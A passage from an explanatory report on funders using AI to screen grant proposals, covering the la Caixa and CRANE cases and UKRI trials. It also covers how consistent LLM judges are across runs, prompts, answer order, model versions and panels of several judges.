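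Screening of this kind is still rare. *Funding by algorithm* (Newman-Griffis et al., 2025), a handbook for research funders, contains five case studies, and only la Caixa's describes software that scores grant proposals before review. In the other four, funders use AI to match reviewers to proposals, identify the output of research, assess its effects on society, or grade journal articles. Science Europe still lists AI-assisted screening among the more experimental ways to manage demand, alongside lotteries.

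### How la Caixa screens proposals

The foundation uses the software in its main biomedical programme, which offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. Reviewers had complained that they often received weak and immature proposals, and the foundation struggles to recruit good reviewers when the workload is heavy. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) described the pilot and its ethics, so 2025 applicants could have read about the method beforehand.

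The foundation trained its three algorithms on successful applications from earlier years, so they check how closely a new proposal resembles past winners. Purdue's model followed a written rubric instead. Science|Business reports that the foundation's own evaluators are sceptical, and describes the process as a statistical check on a proposal's language. A flag therefore means roughly that the proposal doesn't look like the ones the foundation has funded, which could be because it is muddled or because it is unusual.

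Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of an article in *Nature*, gives the figures for the 2025 round:

| Stage | Proposals | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 714 | 100% |
| Flagged by the software | 122 | 17.1% |
| Reinstated by the two people | 46 | 6.4% |
| Rejected at this stage | 76 | 10.6% |
| Sent to specialist reviewers | 638 | 89.4% |
| Funded | 34 | 4.8% |

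The screen reduced the number of proposals specialists had to review by about a tenth, but checking the flagged proposals also took time. If both people read all 122 flagged proposals, they did 244 readings. If three specialists would otherwise have reviewed each of the 76 rejected proposals, the foundation avoided 228 full reviews. A quick check takes much less time than a full review, so the foundation probably still saved time, though less than the number of rejected proposals suggests.

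### What a 38% reinstatement rate means

The two people overturned 46 of the 122 flags (38%), so they were not simply approving the software's choices. Without them, the foundation would have rejected those proposals, which the two reviewers thought deserved a full review.

But 38% is not the software's error rate. The two reviewers upheld 62% of its flags, and judging the software also requires knowing how often they would reject proposals it had *not* flagged. If they would reject only 5% of those, the software is very good at finding proposals they consider hopeless, but if they would reject 62%, its flags are no better than a random selection. The foundation could find out by mixing some unflagged proposals into the pile without identifying them. This would also reduce the risk of automation bias, because the reviewers could no longer assume that every proposal they read had been flagged.

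The 46 reinstated proposals would not all have been false rejections either, since about 95% of the proposals that reached the specialists failed anyway. If the reinstated proposals did as well as the rest, two or three of them won grants. Counting the actual winners is the obvious next step, but a single round is too small to show much, because even if the 46 were exactly as good as the others, there is about a 7% chance that none of them would win. Three similar rounds without a winner would be hard to explain by chance.

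The 76 rejections that the two people upheld are harder to judge. Bouzón-Arnáiz, who speaks for the foundation in the article, says it is removing proposals with "no chance of being finally selected". That may be true, but a screen can look accurate simply because so few proposals win. If the foundation had picked the 76 at random, about 95% of them would have failed anyway, and on average only three or four would have been among the 34 eventual winners.

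The foundation could test the screen directly by sending the rejected proposals to the specialists anyway, without telling them which ones had been rejected. If none of the 76 won a grant, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because 76 proposals chosen at random would include no winners only about one time in 50. The foundation would save no reviewer time that year, but it would learn whether the screen works. It could also send only a sample each year and combine the results.

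### What CRANE told its applicants

CRANE runs on a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which is part of UKRI. In June 2026, CRANE invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months. It had about £580,000 for awards of up to £50,000, enough to fund 11 projects at the maximum or 58 at £10,000 each.

CRANE's call document (2026) describes a fairly conventional review. Reviewers from the network's membership would assess proposals against seven criteria, including novelty, value for money and the importance of the security threat. An award panel would then rank the applications by overall quality, identify any that were not fundable and consider the balance of topics. The panel could favour early-career researchers to break ties.

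A short passage near the end says that CRANE "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and panel members would make the final ranking decisions. In its webinar slides (2026), CRANE told applicants only that AI might be part of the evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations". The summary of the call on CRANE's website did not mention AI in assessment.

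Most applicants would probably have taken this to mean that software would help the reviewers. But the wording is also consistent with what happened. Rejecting half the proposals is an initial assessment of a kind, and a panel can still make the final ranking of the rest. The promise of accountability covers only reviewers and their reviews, and a proposal that software rejects before anyone reads it has no reviewer. The call document does not include the name of a tool, its scoring method, a warning that it could reject proposals, or an appeal procedure.

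### From the deadline to the second review

Proposals were due on 31 July, the panel was to meet in the first or second week of September, and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September. That left only about five weeks, mostly in August, for the reviews. But to speed up the review, CRANE had required every applicant to submit an expression of interest by 13 July, with a title, keywords and a budget range. So more than two weeks before the deadline, it had a good idea of how many proposals to expect.

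The proposals were also short, with a limit of 4,000 words for the largest awards and 1,500 for the smallest. At 250 words a minute, a 4,000-word proposal takes 16 minutes to read. If the software had rejected 100 proposals of that length, one person could have read them all in about 27 hours. Reading a proposal is enough to notice that the software has missed a section or got the topic wrong, though it is not a proper assessment. A check like la Caixa's therefore looks feasible even on CRANE's timetable.

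Times Higher Education first reported the story on 25 September, two weeks after the planned date for results. On 5 October it reported that CRANE would review all the applications again, including those that had passed the first screening. UKRI also drew criticism, although the call was CRANE's.

Reviewing everything again is slower than reviewing only the rejected half, but fairer. The awards come from a fixed budget, so the reinstated proposals compete with those the software passed. If each half had gone through a different process, the panel would have had to compare grades that might not mean the same thing. The drawback is that an applicant who did well the first time can now lose.

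The second review has also used up time. CRANE planned for projects to start between October and December 2026 and finish by June 2027. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page still showed the call as closed and listed no awards from it.

The applicants were unusually well placed to object. Each had to be a full member of the network, which also supplied the reviewers, so the applicants the software rejected were colleagues of the people running the call. They were also experts in a relevant field, and one of the call's themes was how to avoid automation bias and "maintain meaningful human control" when people work with AI. It took a public backlash to get the rejected proposals a second look. Applicants who don't know one another, such as undergraduates applying for a summer fellowship, would find it much harder to create one.

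### How the schemes differ

The size of the cut matters as much as the human check. La Caixa rejected 11% of its applications at this stage, and CRANE rejected half. If both screens had been no better than chance, la Caixa would have lost about a tenth of its eventual winners and CRANE about half. CRANE therefore needed a far more accurate tool to keep its losses as low as la Caixa's. The consultancy Technopolis Group notes that in competitive calls the decisive choices often fall in the middle of the range, and a cut that removes half the proposals falls there. La Caixa's reviewers overturned 38% of the flags when the software flagged only about one proposal in six. They would probably have overturned a larger share if it had flagged half, because the extra proposals would have been stronger.

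The schemes also differ in where people spend their time. La Caixa's two checkers read the proposals that the software would reject, where its mistakes harm applicants most. The coordinator at Purdue started with the model's highest scores and had only seconds for each application, so a good student whom the model had underrated could easily go unnoticed near the bottom of the list. Purdue's order is better suited to checking whether the highest-scoring applicants deserve their places.

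Human review is more likely to change the result for applications near the funding cutoff. Most of those at the very bottom would be rejected anyway, and most at the top would be funded. Checking the bottom is still worthwhile when the software can reject applications outright, because nobody would otherwise see the ones it rejects.

Applicants to la Caixa could also have read its team's published account of the method, while CRANE's applicants had only one ambiguous sentence and a line on a slide. If CRANE had written that software might reject a proposal before anyone read it, members could have objected in June, before they spent weeks on their applications, and CRANE could have changed the plan easily.

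At la Caixa, people are also accountable for each rejection, because two of them upheld the flag and the foundation can ask them why. At CRANE, nobody had judged the individual proposal, so the complaints went to the network and its funder. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* sets out penalties for research misconduct involving these tools, including an indefinite ban on applying for funding. Such rules can deal with a researcher who misuses a chatbot, but they are less useful when an organisation sets up a stage in which no individual decides anything.

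### Who does the triage at UKRI

UKRI announced its own reforms to grant assessment in September 2026, the month the CRANE story broke. Salmon counts eight measures and links them to UKRI's promise to cut processing times sharply by 2031. UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs that the organisation had "gulped" when he set the target.

According to *Improving the funding service*, UKRI is testing an initial triage by its staff that includes "staff-led desk rejection", which means turning down an application without sending it to reviewers. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research funding works, is supporting the test. UKRI also plans to make more use of distributed peer review and to interview applicants for some higher-risk awards. Interviews are a useful check now that software can write a convincing proposal, because applicants have to explain the idea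 themselves.

Under staff triage, it is clear who is responsible, since a UKRI employee makes the decision and UKRI has to defend it. But the employee may not know the field, and "staff-led" does not clearly rule out help from software. If a model ranked the applications first and a busy official looked only at the lowest-ranked ones, the process would be close to la Caixa's, and its quality would depend on how carefully the official read them.

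UKRI is studying AI triage separately. *AI in Funding*, from the Research on Research Institute, describes a talk by Ben Steyn, who co-heads the Metascience Unit, on projects that test AI desk rejection, AI reviewers and AI meta-reviewers, which combine the opinions of other reviewers. Francesco Osborne leads one project at the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi) on a grant of about £200,000, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. His team set out to test using models to remove weak proposals, act as a third reviewer, act as a meta-reviewer, and score individual criteria such as originality through specialised agents. The project was to run for 12 months and deliver its results by October 2026.

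The team has access to both funded and unfunded applications from past UKRI rounds, so it can use rounds without early triage to count how many funded proposals a model would have removed. La Caixa's live scheme cannot provide this count, because nobody learns what specialists would have thought of the proposals it rejects early. The team needs to use rounds that the model has not trained on, or the model may already have learned the results.

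Suppose a past round had 500 applications and 100 awards. A model that removed the 50 lowest-ranked applications might remove two of the winners, while a random cut of the same size would remove ten on average. If the model removed 250, it might remove 25 winners, compared with an average of 50 for a random cut. Both results are better than chance, but the larger cut would eliminate a quarter of the projects the funder chose. A funder that had these figures for several sizes of cut could decide how many good proposals it is prepared to lose before it rejects anyone.

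## How consistent model judges are, with themselves and with each other

A trial on past applications can show how many eventual winners a model would have removed, but a second run of the same model might remove different ones. Exam grading gives an idea of how often that happens. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 435 geometry papers from a Belgian university entrance exam four times. Two runs differed by an average of only 0.58 points out of 40, and about half the candidates got exactly the same total every time, but 23 candidates (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Another 128 passed every time, so about 15% of those who passed at least once also failed at least once.

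### Why the same text gets different grades

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. If the probabilities for a proposal's grade are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5, the model will give the proposal a 5 in about 40% of runs.

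A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If option *i* has probability *p_i* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely option, here the 4.

Grades can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, which in theory should make them identical. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models by asking each question 20 times at temperature zero. On some questions, the models found for one party in some runs and for the other party in the rest.

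Rounding is one likely reason. Computers round most numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. When two words are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. Some models also use only part of their network for each piece of text, and other customers' requests may affect which part. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, treats these causes as hypotheses because the study measured how much verdicts change but didn't isolate the cause. Some models don't let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's o1, for example, had it fixed at 1.

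### How much grades change between runs

Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from that pair's majority verdict. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both answers in each pair were good, which made the choice unusually hard. The main experiment also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the changes in verdict may be due to order rather than chance.

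Ayyagari kept the order fixed and ran a much larger test, also at temperature zero. Four judges each compared answers from ten chatbots with a standard answer to each question, and repeated every comparison ten times. The chance that two runs disagreed about a comparison ranged from 0.13% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of questions. These figures are higher than they would be by the measure used in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. If a comparison comes out nine to one over ten runs, that measure gives 10%, but 20% of the possible pairs of runs disagree.

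With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the verdict changed between runs in only one comparison in eight on the main set of questions, but in those cases any two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. The overall ranking of the chatbots was much steadier, and Gemini's top five were the same in all ten runs. Each chatbot's position rested on hundreds of verdicts, so the changes largely cancelled out. An application may get only one grade, so the steady ranking is less reassuring for applicants.

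High reliability figures can also be falsely reassuring, because they depend on how varied the papers are. Schaus and Ronval report an intraclass correlation of 0.991 for their examination, which means that roughly 99% of the variation in scores came from differences between the papers and the rest from differences between runs. The candidates' scores had a standard deviation of about 8.6 points. If it had been only 2 points, the same variation between runs would have given a correlation of about 0.86. Polished grant proposals are probably more alike than examination papers, so more of them will be close to the cut-off.

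*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) also found high reliability without identical grades. Three models graded each of 996 short answers three times, with intraclass correlations of 0.935 to 0.977, but two runs of the same model gave exactly the same score in only 36% to 72% of cases. The average difference was at most about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, which matters only to someone close to a cutoff.

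Judges seem to repeat themselves less on open-ended questions. For Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, three freely downloadable models did three kinds of task three times each with sampling on. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of runs:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so alpha can be interpreted like kappa. When the models checked whether a summary contradicted its article, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

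Newer judges at temperature zero are much more consistent. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They repeated the grading three to five times for 16 of the models, and repeatability averaged 0.94 out of 1 on ordinary chatbot conversations and 0.91 on a harder set of questions. They turned off caching, in which a system returns a stored answer instead of producing a new one, because it could make a judge look perfectly consistent without having graded anything twice.

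The Belgian method may also make grades more consistent. The model answered 28 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and an ordinary program added up the points. In 97% of cases, the model gave the same answer to a question in all four runs. Agreement was lower, at 88% and 92%, for two criteria on a written proof, where the model had to decide whether the argument was good enough. Most of a grant rubric is closer to that than to checking an equation. Still, some criteria would be easy to split up. For example, Purdue's initiative criterion, worth 0 to 3 points, could become three yes-or-no questions worth a point each.

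### Is it better to fix the grade or repeat it?

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off sampling (setting the temperature to zero) makes judges less accurate. On the summaries, Qwen 3 matched human labels 79.2% of the time without sampling and 79.4% in an average single run with it. The differences for the other two models were 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points. All three differences are about the size of the normal variation between runs or smaller, so they are weak evidence that turning off sampling reduces accuracy.

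The case for repeating the grading is stronger, because a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points compared with a single run. Setting the temperature to zero and grading once gives a steadier answer, but not necessarily the one the model would give most often over many runs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates how many runs are needed for a stable majority verdict. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three runs, and 95% took 11, but the harder half of the questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. A funder could therefore grade everything a few times and save the extra runs for applications near the cut-off. At 11 runs each, Purdue's $25 bill for 1,200 statements would have been about $275. The extra runs only establish this judge's most common verdict, which may still be wrong.

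The study also scored each answer separately. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, so if one application scores 7 and another scores 8 on one run each, that is not good evidence that the second is better.

### Changes of wording, layout and scale

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing language models with two checks that psychologists use. Test-retest reliability compares repeated runs of the same prompt. Parallel-forms reliability compares prompts that mean the same thing in different words, and it is needed because repeating an identical prompt can't show whether a grade depends on the prompt's wording.

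In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 runs. A few of those changes may be due to chance, since some pairs were almost evenly balanced. Thelwall and colleagues used ten prompts for each application, combining five wordings of the request with two versions of the general instructions, so no single phrasing determined the score.

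Even trivial edits to the prompt can also change what a model's grades mean. The consistency check that Choi and colleagues use requires such edits to shift the meaning of each grade by less than 10%. When the models rated the factual consistency of summaries, the shift was 5% for GPT-4o but 92% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The effect of an application's layout is harder to assess. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four models at RAND, an American research organisation. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the models gave the expected score 35% to 52.5% of the time after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation, compared with 60% after a paraphrase. The researchers conclude that changes in layout affect the scores more than changes in wording. But the models gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time when they graded exact copies of the essays,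 so layout probably didn't cause most of the misses.

Their other tests gave mixed results. On one yes-or-no task about harmful content, layout changes lowered the match from 68% for exact copies to between 50% and 62%. On another, paraphrasing lowered it more than layout changes did. Each test used only ten essays, so the study is more useful as a design to copy than as a measurement. Dev and colleagues have released the software free, so an organisation can run the same tests on its own applications.

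The grading scale can also change a model's scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score 5,497 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. Each model's three scores for an item nearly matched on tasks with fairly clear answers, such as judging whether a statement is toxic, where the intraclass correlation averaged about 0.95. For open-ended chatbot answers, the average was 0.74, and the small Mistral 7B model reached only 0.48. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so part of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs.

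Li and colleagues found that the 0-to-5 scale matched human scores best overall, but the 0-to-10 scale matched them best on the chatbot answers. A funder should probably test scales on its own material before choosing one, and it shouldn't change scales partway through a round.

### Which answer comes first

When a judge compares two applications, their order in the prompt can affect the result. Repeating the comparison in the same order won't reveal this. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of proposals. In 60 pairs it always picks the better one, and in the other 40 it always picks whichever comes first. Running the same prompts again will produce the same verdicts, but swapping the proposals in each pair will change 40 of them. Across both orders, the proposal shown first wins 70% of the time.

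The most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, had almost exactly this much bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was also very repeatable (0.988) but clearly biased, choosing the answer in one position about 62.5% of the time. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports a repeatability above 0.95 also check for position bias.

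More capable judges tend to be less sensitive to the order of the answers, but it still affects them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts from a very small Qwen model and 12% to 15% from more capable MiniMax models. Hard questions can make the problem worse. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order changed 13% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on ordinary conversations and 38% on harder questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, were steadier on the harder set. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in several of the newer models, which might do better with it on.

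The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. Doing this for fifty proposals would raise the cost from under $6 to about $11, at the price Ding and colleagues paid per comparison. A judge that grades one application at a time avoids the problem because there is no first or second text.

### When the model changes

A supplier can update a model without changing the name customers use for it. If that happens partway through a round, early and late applicants get different judges, and the funder may not notice.

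Ayyagari compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges of the same ten chatbots. The two versions disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 possible pairs of chatbots, while two runs of version 4.5 disagreed on about 2 pairs on average.

Many suppliers let customers request a specific version, and a funder should do so. But suppliers also retire old versions. Ayyagari planned to test an earlier Gemini model, but it disappeared from the platform during the study. A funder re-examining a rejection six months later may be unable to run the original judge again, so it should keep the full prompt, the exact text the model received and the complete answer. Alternatively, it can use a downloadable model on its own machines, as Thelwall and colleagues did, and keep the same version for as long as it likes.

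### Strict judges and judges that rank differently

Different models can disagree even if each one is perfectly consistent. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 pairs, for a kappa of 0.51. In Ayyagari's study, Kendall's tau between two judges' rankings of the chatbots ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 on one set of questions, so two judges ordered between 3 and 13 of the 45 pairs of chatbots differently. Some answers in that set were cut short, which may have increased the disagreement.

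Models disagree partly because some grade more harshly than others. On another set of chatbot answers, the average score ranged from 7.64 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge to 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the study of short answers, the three models' averages were much closer, at 2.16, 2.08 and 1.99 out of 4.

An invented example shows when severity matters. Three judges grade four applications for two awards:

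| Application | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| R | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| S | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Winners | P and Q | P and Q | P and R |

Judge B gives every application two points less than Judge A does, but they choose the same winners. Judge C gives the same average score as Judge A, but picks applicant R for an award that Judge A gives to applicant Q. If all the judges grade all the applications, Judge B's lower scores reduce every application's average by the same amount, so only Judge C's different ranking can affect who wins.

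The choice of statistic therefore matters. Li and colleagues use a version of the intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement, so it counts a difference in severity as disagreement. It gives only 0.45 for Judges A and B, but 0.84 for Judges A and C. A funder that chose its judges by this figure would prefer A and C, the pair that disagrees about the winners. An ordinary correlation, which ignores severity, gives 1 for A and B and 0.8 for A and C.

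Differences in severity matter when the judges divide the work. Suppose Judge B grades P and Q while Judge A grades R and S. P and R both get 7, and Q and S both get 6. R then gets an award instead of Q, even though both judges would have ranked Q above R. A fixed pass mark causes a similar problem. If the pass mark were 7 and each judge graded all four applications, Judge A would pass three and Judge B only one. An unnoticed model update can have the same effect if the new version is stricter.

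Choi and colleagues use a statistical model that separates strictness from the ability to tell good texts from bad ones. The probability that a text of quality θ gets a grade of *k* or higher is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a text has an even chance of getting at least grade *k*, so a strict judge has high thresholds. The number α measures how sharply the grades respond to quality. If α is close to zero, good and bad proposals get much the same grades, and adjusting for strictness won't separate them.

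Judges can also be harsher on some kinds of applications than on others. A model that takes a point off every theoretical proposal but not applied ones changes the ranking, even though its average score may look only slightly low. Comparing the judges' averages for each subject or type of applicant would help reveal this.

### A test to run before the round

An organisation can measure most of this before it accepts any applications. It needs about 200 applications from an earlier round, the rubric it plans to use and a fixed version of the model. It should choose the cut-off in advance and include plenty of applications close to it in the sample.

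The first step is to grade every application five times with the same prompt and with caching off. The second is to grade them five more times, wording the prompt differently each time. The third is to grade five copies of each application with the original prompt, varying the line breaks, spacing and file type. If the judge compares applications in pairs, each pair should also be presented in both orders. The three steps take 3,000 gradings, which cost a little over $60 at Purdue's price.

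The organisation should then count how many applications land above the cut-off in some runs and below it in others. For a scheme with 40 places, the results might look like this:

| What changes between the five runs | Applications that cross the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Wording of the prompt | 18 |
| Layout of the application | 9 |

The first row is the baseline for the other two. In this invented case, changing the layout makes almost no difference, but changing the wording more than doubles the number of applicants whose result depends on the run. Eight crossings are only 4% of the applications, but only 40 places are available.

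A small sample can hide a serious problem. If none of ten applications crosses the cut-off, the true rate could still be as high as one in four. If none of 200 does, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. The organisation should also count answers that its software can't read. In one of Ayyagari's early trials, about 24% of one judge's answers were unusable, mostly because they hit the length limit before giving a verdict. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem.

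During the live round, staff can regrade the same 20 old applications every week. If the scores shift by more than they did in the test, the supplier may have changed the model, and grading should stop until someone finds out whether it did. Staff can also regrade the new applications closest to the cut-off and pass any whose score crosses it to a human reviewer before the rejections go out.

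## How to combine several judges into one ranking

Regrading shows how much a single judge varies. A funder can also have several models grade each application, but they can make up for one another's mistakes only if they make different ones.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Suppose a proposal deserves a 5, but every model on the panel adds a point for confident prose. Chance also moves each grade up or down a little, so three judges might give 6.5, 5.6 and 5.9, which average 6.0. With a hundred such judges, the effect of chance would almost disappear, but the average would still be about a point too high.

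The general rule is short if all the judges are equally accurate. Let *v* be the variance of one judge's error (the square of its standard deviation) and *r* the correlation between two judges' errors. The average of *n* judges then has an error variance of

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Dividing *v* by the whole expression gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent judges would carry the same information as the panel:

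n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges are worth nine votes if *r* is 0 and one vote if *r* is 1. If *r* is above 0, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/*r* votes. For example, if nine judges are worth two votes, *r* is about 0.44, and adding more judges like them could not raise the panel's worth above about 2.3 votes.

In the formula, *r* is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their grades. Two excellent judges will give similar grades because both grade accurately, even if their errors are uncorrelated. To calculate *r*, a funder therefore needs trusted grades for a sample of applications, against which it can measure each judge's errors.

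Running one model several times reduces only the random differences between its runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times each. Differences between runs made up only 7.8% of the variation in scores. Differences in severity between models made up 16.7%, and another 14.3% came from individual models scoring particular essays unusually high or low.

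### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r* for nine models from seven suppliers. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

Kohli defines effective votes by the formula above, which comes from survey statistics. To find *r*, Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item, then averaged the correlations for the 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes (rounded to "two" in the title). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 2.56. In another of Kohli's tests, where the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers, *r* was 0.44.

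| Test | *r* | Effective votes | Panel correct | Best judge correct | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

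The last column shows the estimated result of a majority vote if each judge had kept its own error rates but made errors independently of the others. The real panel scored about 7 to 22 percentage points below that estimate, and in three of the four tests the best single judge did better than the panel.

Panels can still be useful. Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking the judges against known answers, which a funder may not have. On the first test, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average.

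Question difficulty explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, *r* fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Pairs of models from the same supplier had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. If one model is given several personas, as in the council that Thorne and colleagues tested, every vote still comes from the same model.

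Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This is probably too high, because the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, which ignores any habits that some of them share, and because the answer key came from the same annotators.

None of these tasks is much like grading a proposal, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so a funder should measure *r* on its own applications. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 to 300 items. A large panel is unlikely to be worth the money, since five of the nine judges together were already equivalent to 1.96 votes on average.

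### Newer judges repeat each other's confident errors

Newer models also share errors when they grade with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two decision models in September and October 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Because it works differently from a language model, it might make different mistakes.

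The researchers took the 84 wrong grades in which a decision model called Jev had been most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of texts. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong grade in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so about 50% of the time, judging by how often each gave that wrong grade to similar texts. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three suppliers also repeated most of these errors.

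Some of the errors may be the human raters' rather than the models'. Where a text had several raters, they had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Whether the raters or the models were wrong, the funder would rarely have learned from a second or third model that there was anything to check.

### Anchor applications

Judges can differ greatly in severity. In Sunkavalli's test, the most lenient of 12 judges averaged 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Models from 2026 also differ in severity. When three judges checked the same assertions in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%.

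These differences distort a ranking only when different judges grade different applications. A funder can usually afford to have every judge grade every application, since three models could each grade Purdue's 1,200 statements for about $75 in total. But if a supplier retires a model halfway through a round, that model will have graded only some of the applications.

A funder can correct for harsh or lenient judges by having every judge grade the same set of anchor applications. In an invented example, Judge A grades applications K, L and M, and Judge B grades N, O and P. Both judges also grade 30 anchors from an earlier round, which a human panel gave an average of 6. Judge A gives the anchors an average of 7 and Judge B gives them an average of 5, so the funder subtracts a point from Judge A's grades for K, L and M and adds a point to Judge B's grades for N, O and P.

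| Application | Judge | Original grade (rank) | Corrected grade (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | A | 8.4 (1st) | 7.4 (2nd) |
| L | A | 7.6 (2nd) | 6.6 (4th) |
| M | A | 6.9 (4th) | 5.9 (5th) |
| N | B | 7.2 (3rd) | 8.2 (1st) |
| O | B | 6.3 (5th) | 7.3 (3rd) |
| P | B | 4.8 (6th) | 5.8 (6th) |

The correction moves an award to O from L, which would otherwise win because it had a lenient judge. The human scores matter only if the funder has a pass mark. For a ranking, it's enough to know that Judge A grades the same work two points higher than Judge B.

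A funder can skip the anchors and subtract each judge's own average instead if each judge gets a large random share of the applications. But if one judge grades all the physics proposals in a strong year for physics, subtracting that judge's average would remove a real difference in quality.

The correction also needs enough anchors. If the gap between a judge's grade and the panel's varies across applications with a standard deviation of 1 point, that judge's correction has a standard error of about 0.6 points with three anchors and about 0.2 with thirty.

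When many judges each grade some of the applications, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate all the corrections together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one to summaries of texts. The logarithm of the odds that judge *r* gives text *i* a grade of *c* + 1 instead of *c* on criterion *d* is

θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the text, ρ the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the criterion and τ the difficulty of reaching the next grade. The sets of texts that the judges grade must overlap, through anchors or otherwise. If they don't, the model can't distinguish a strict judge from a weak set of texts.

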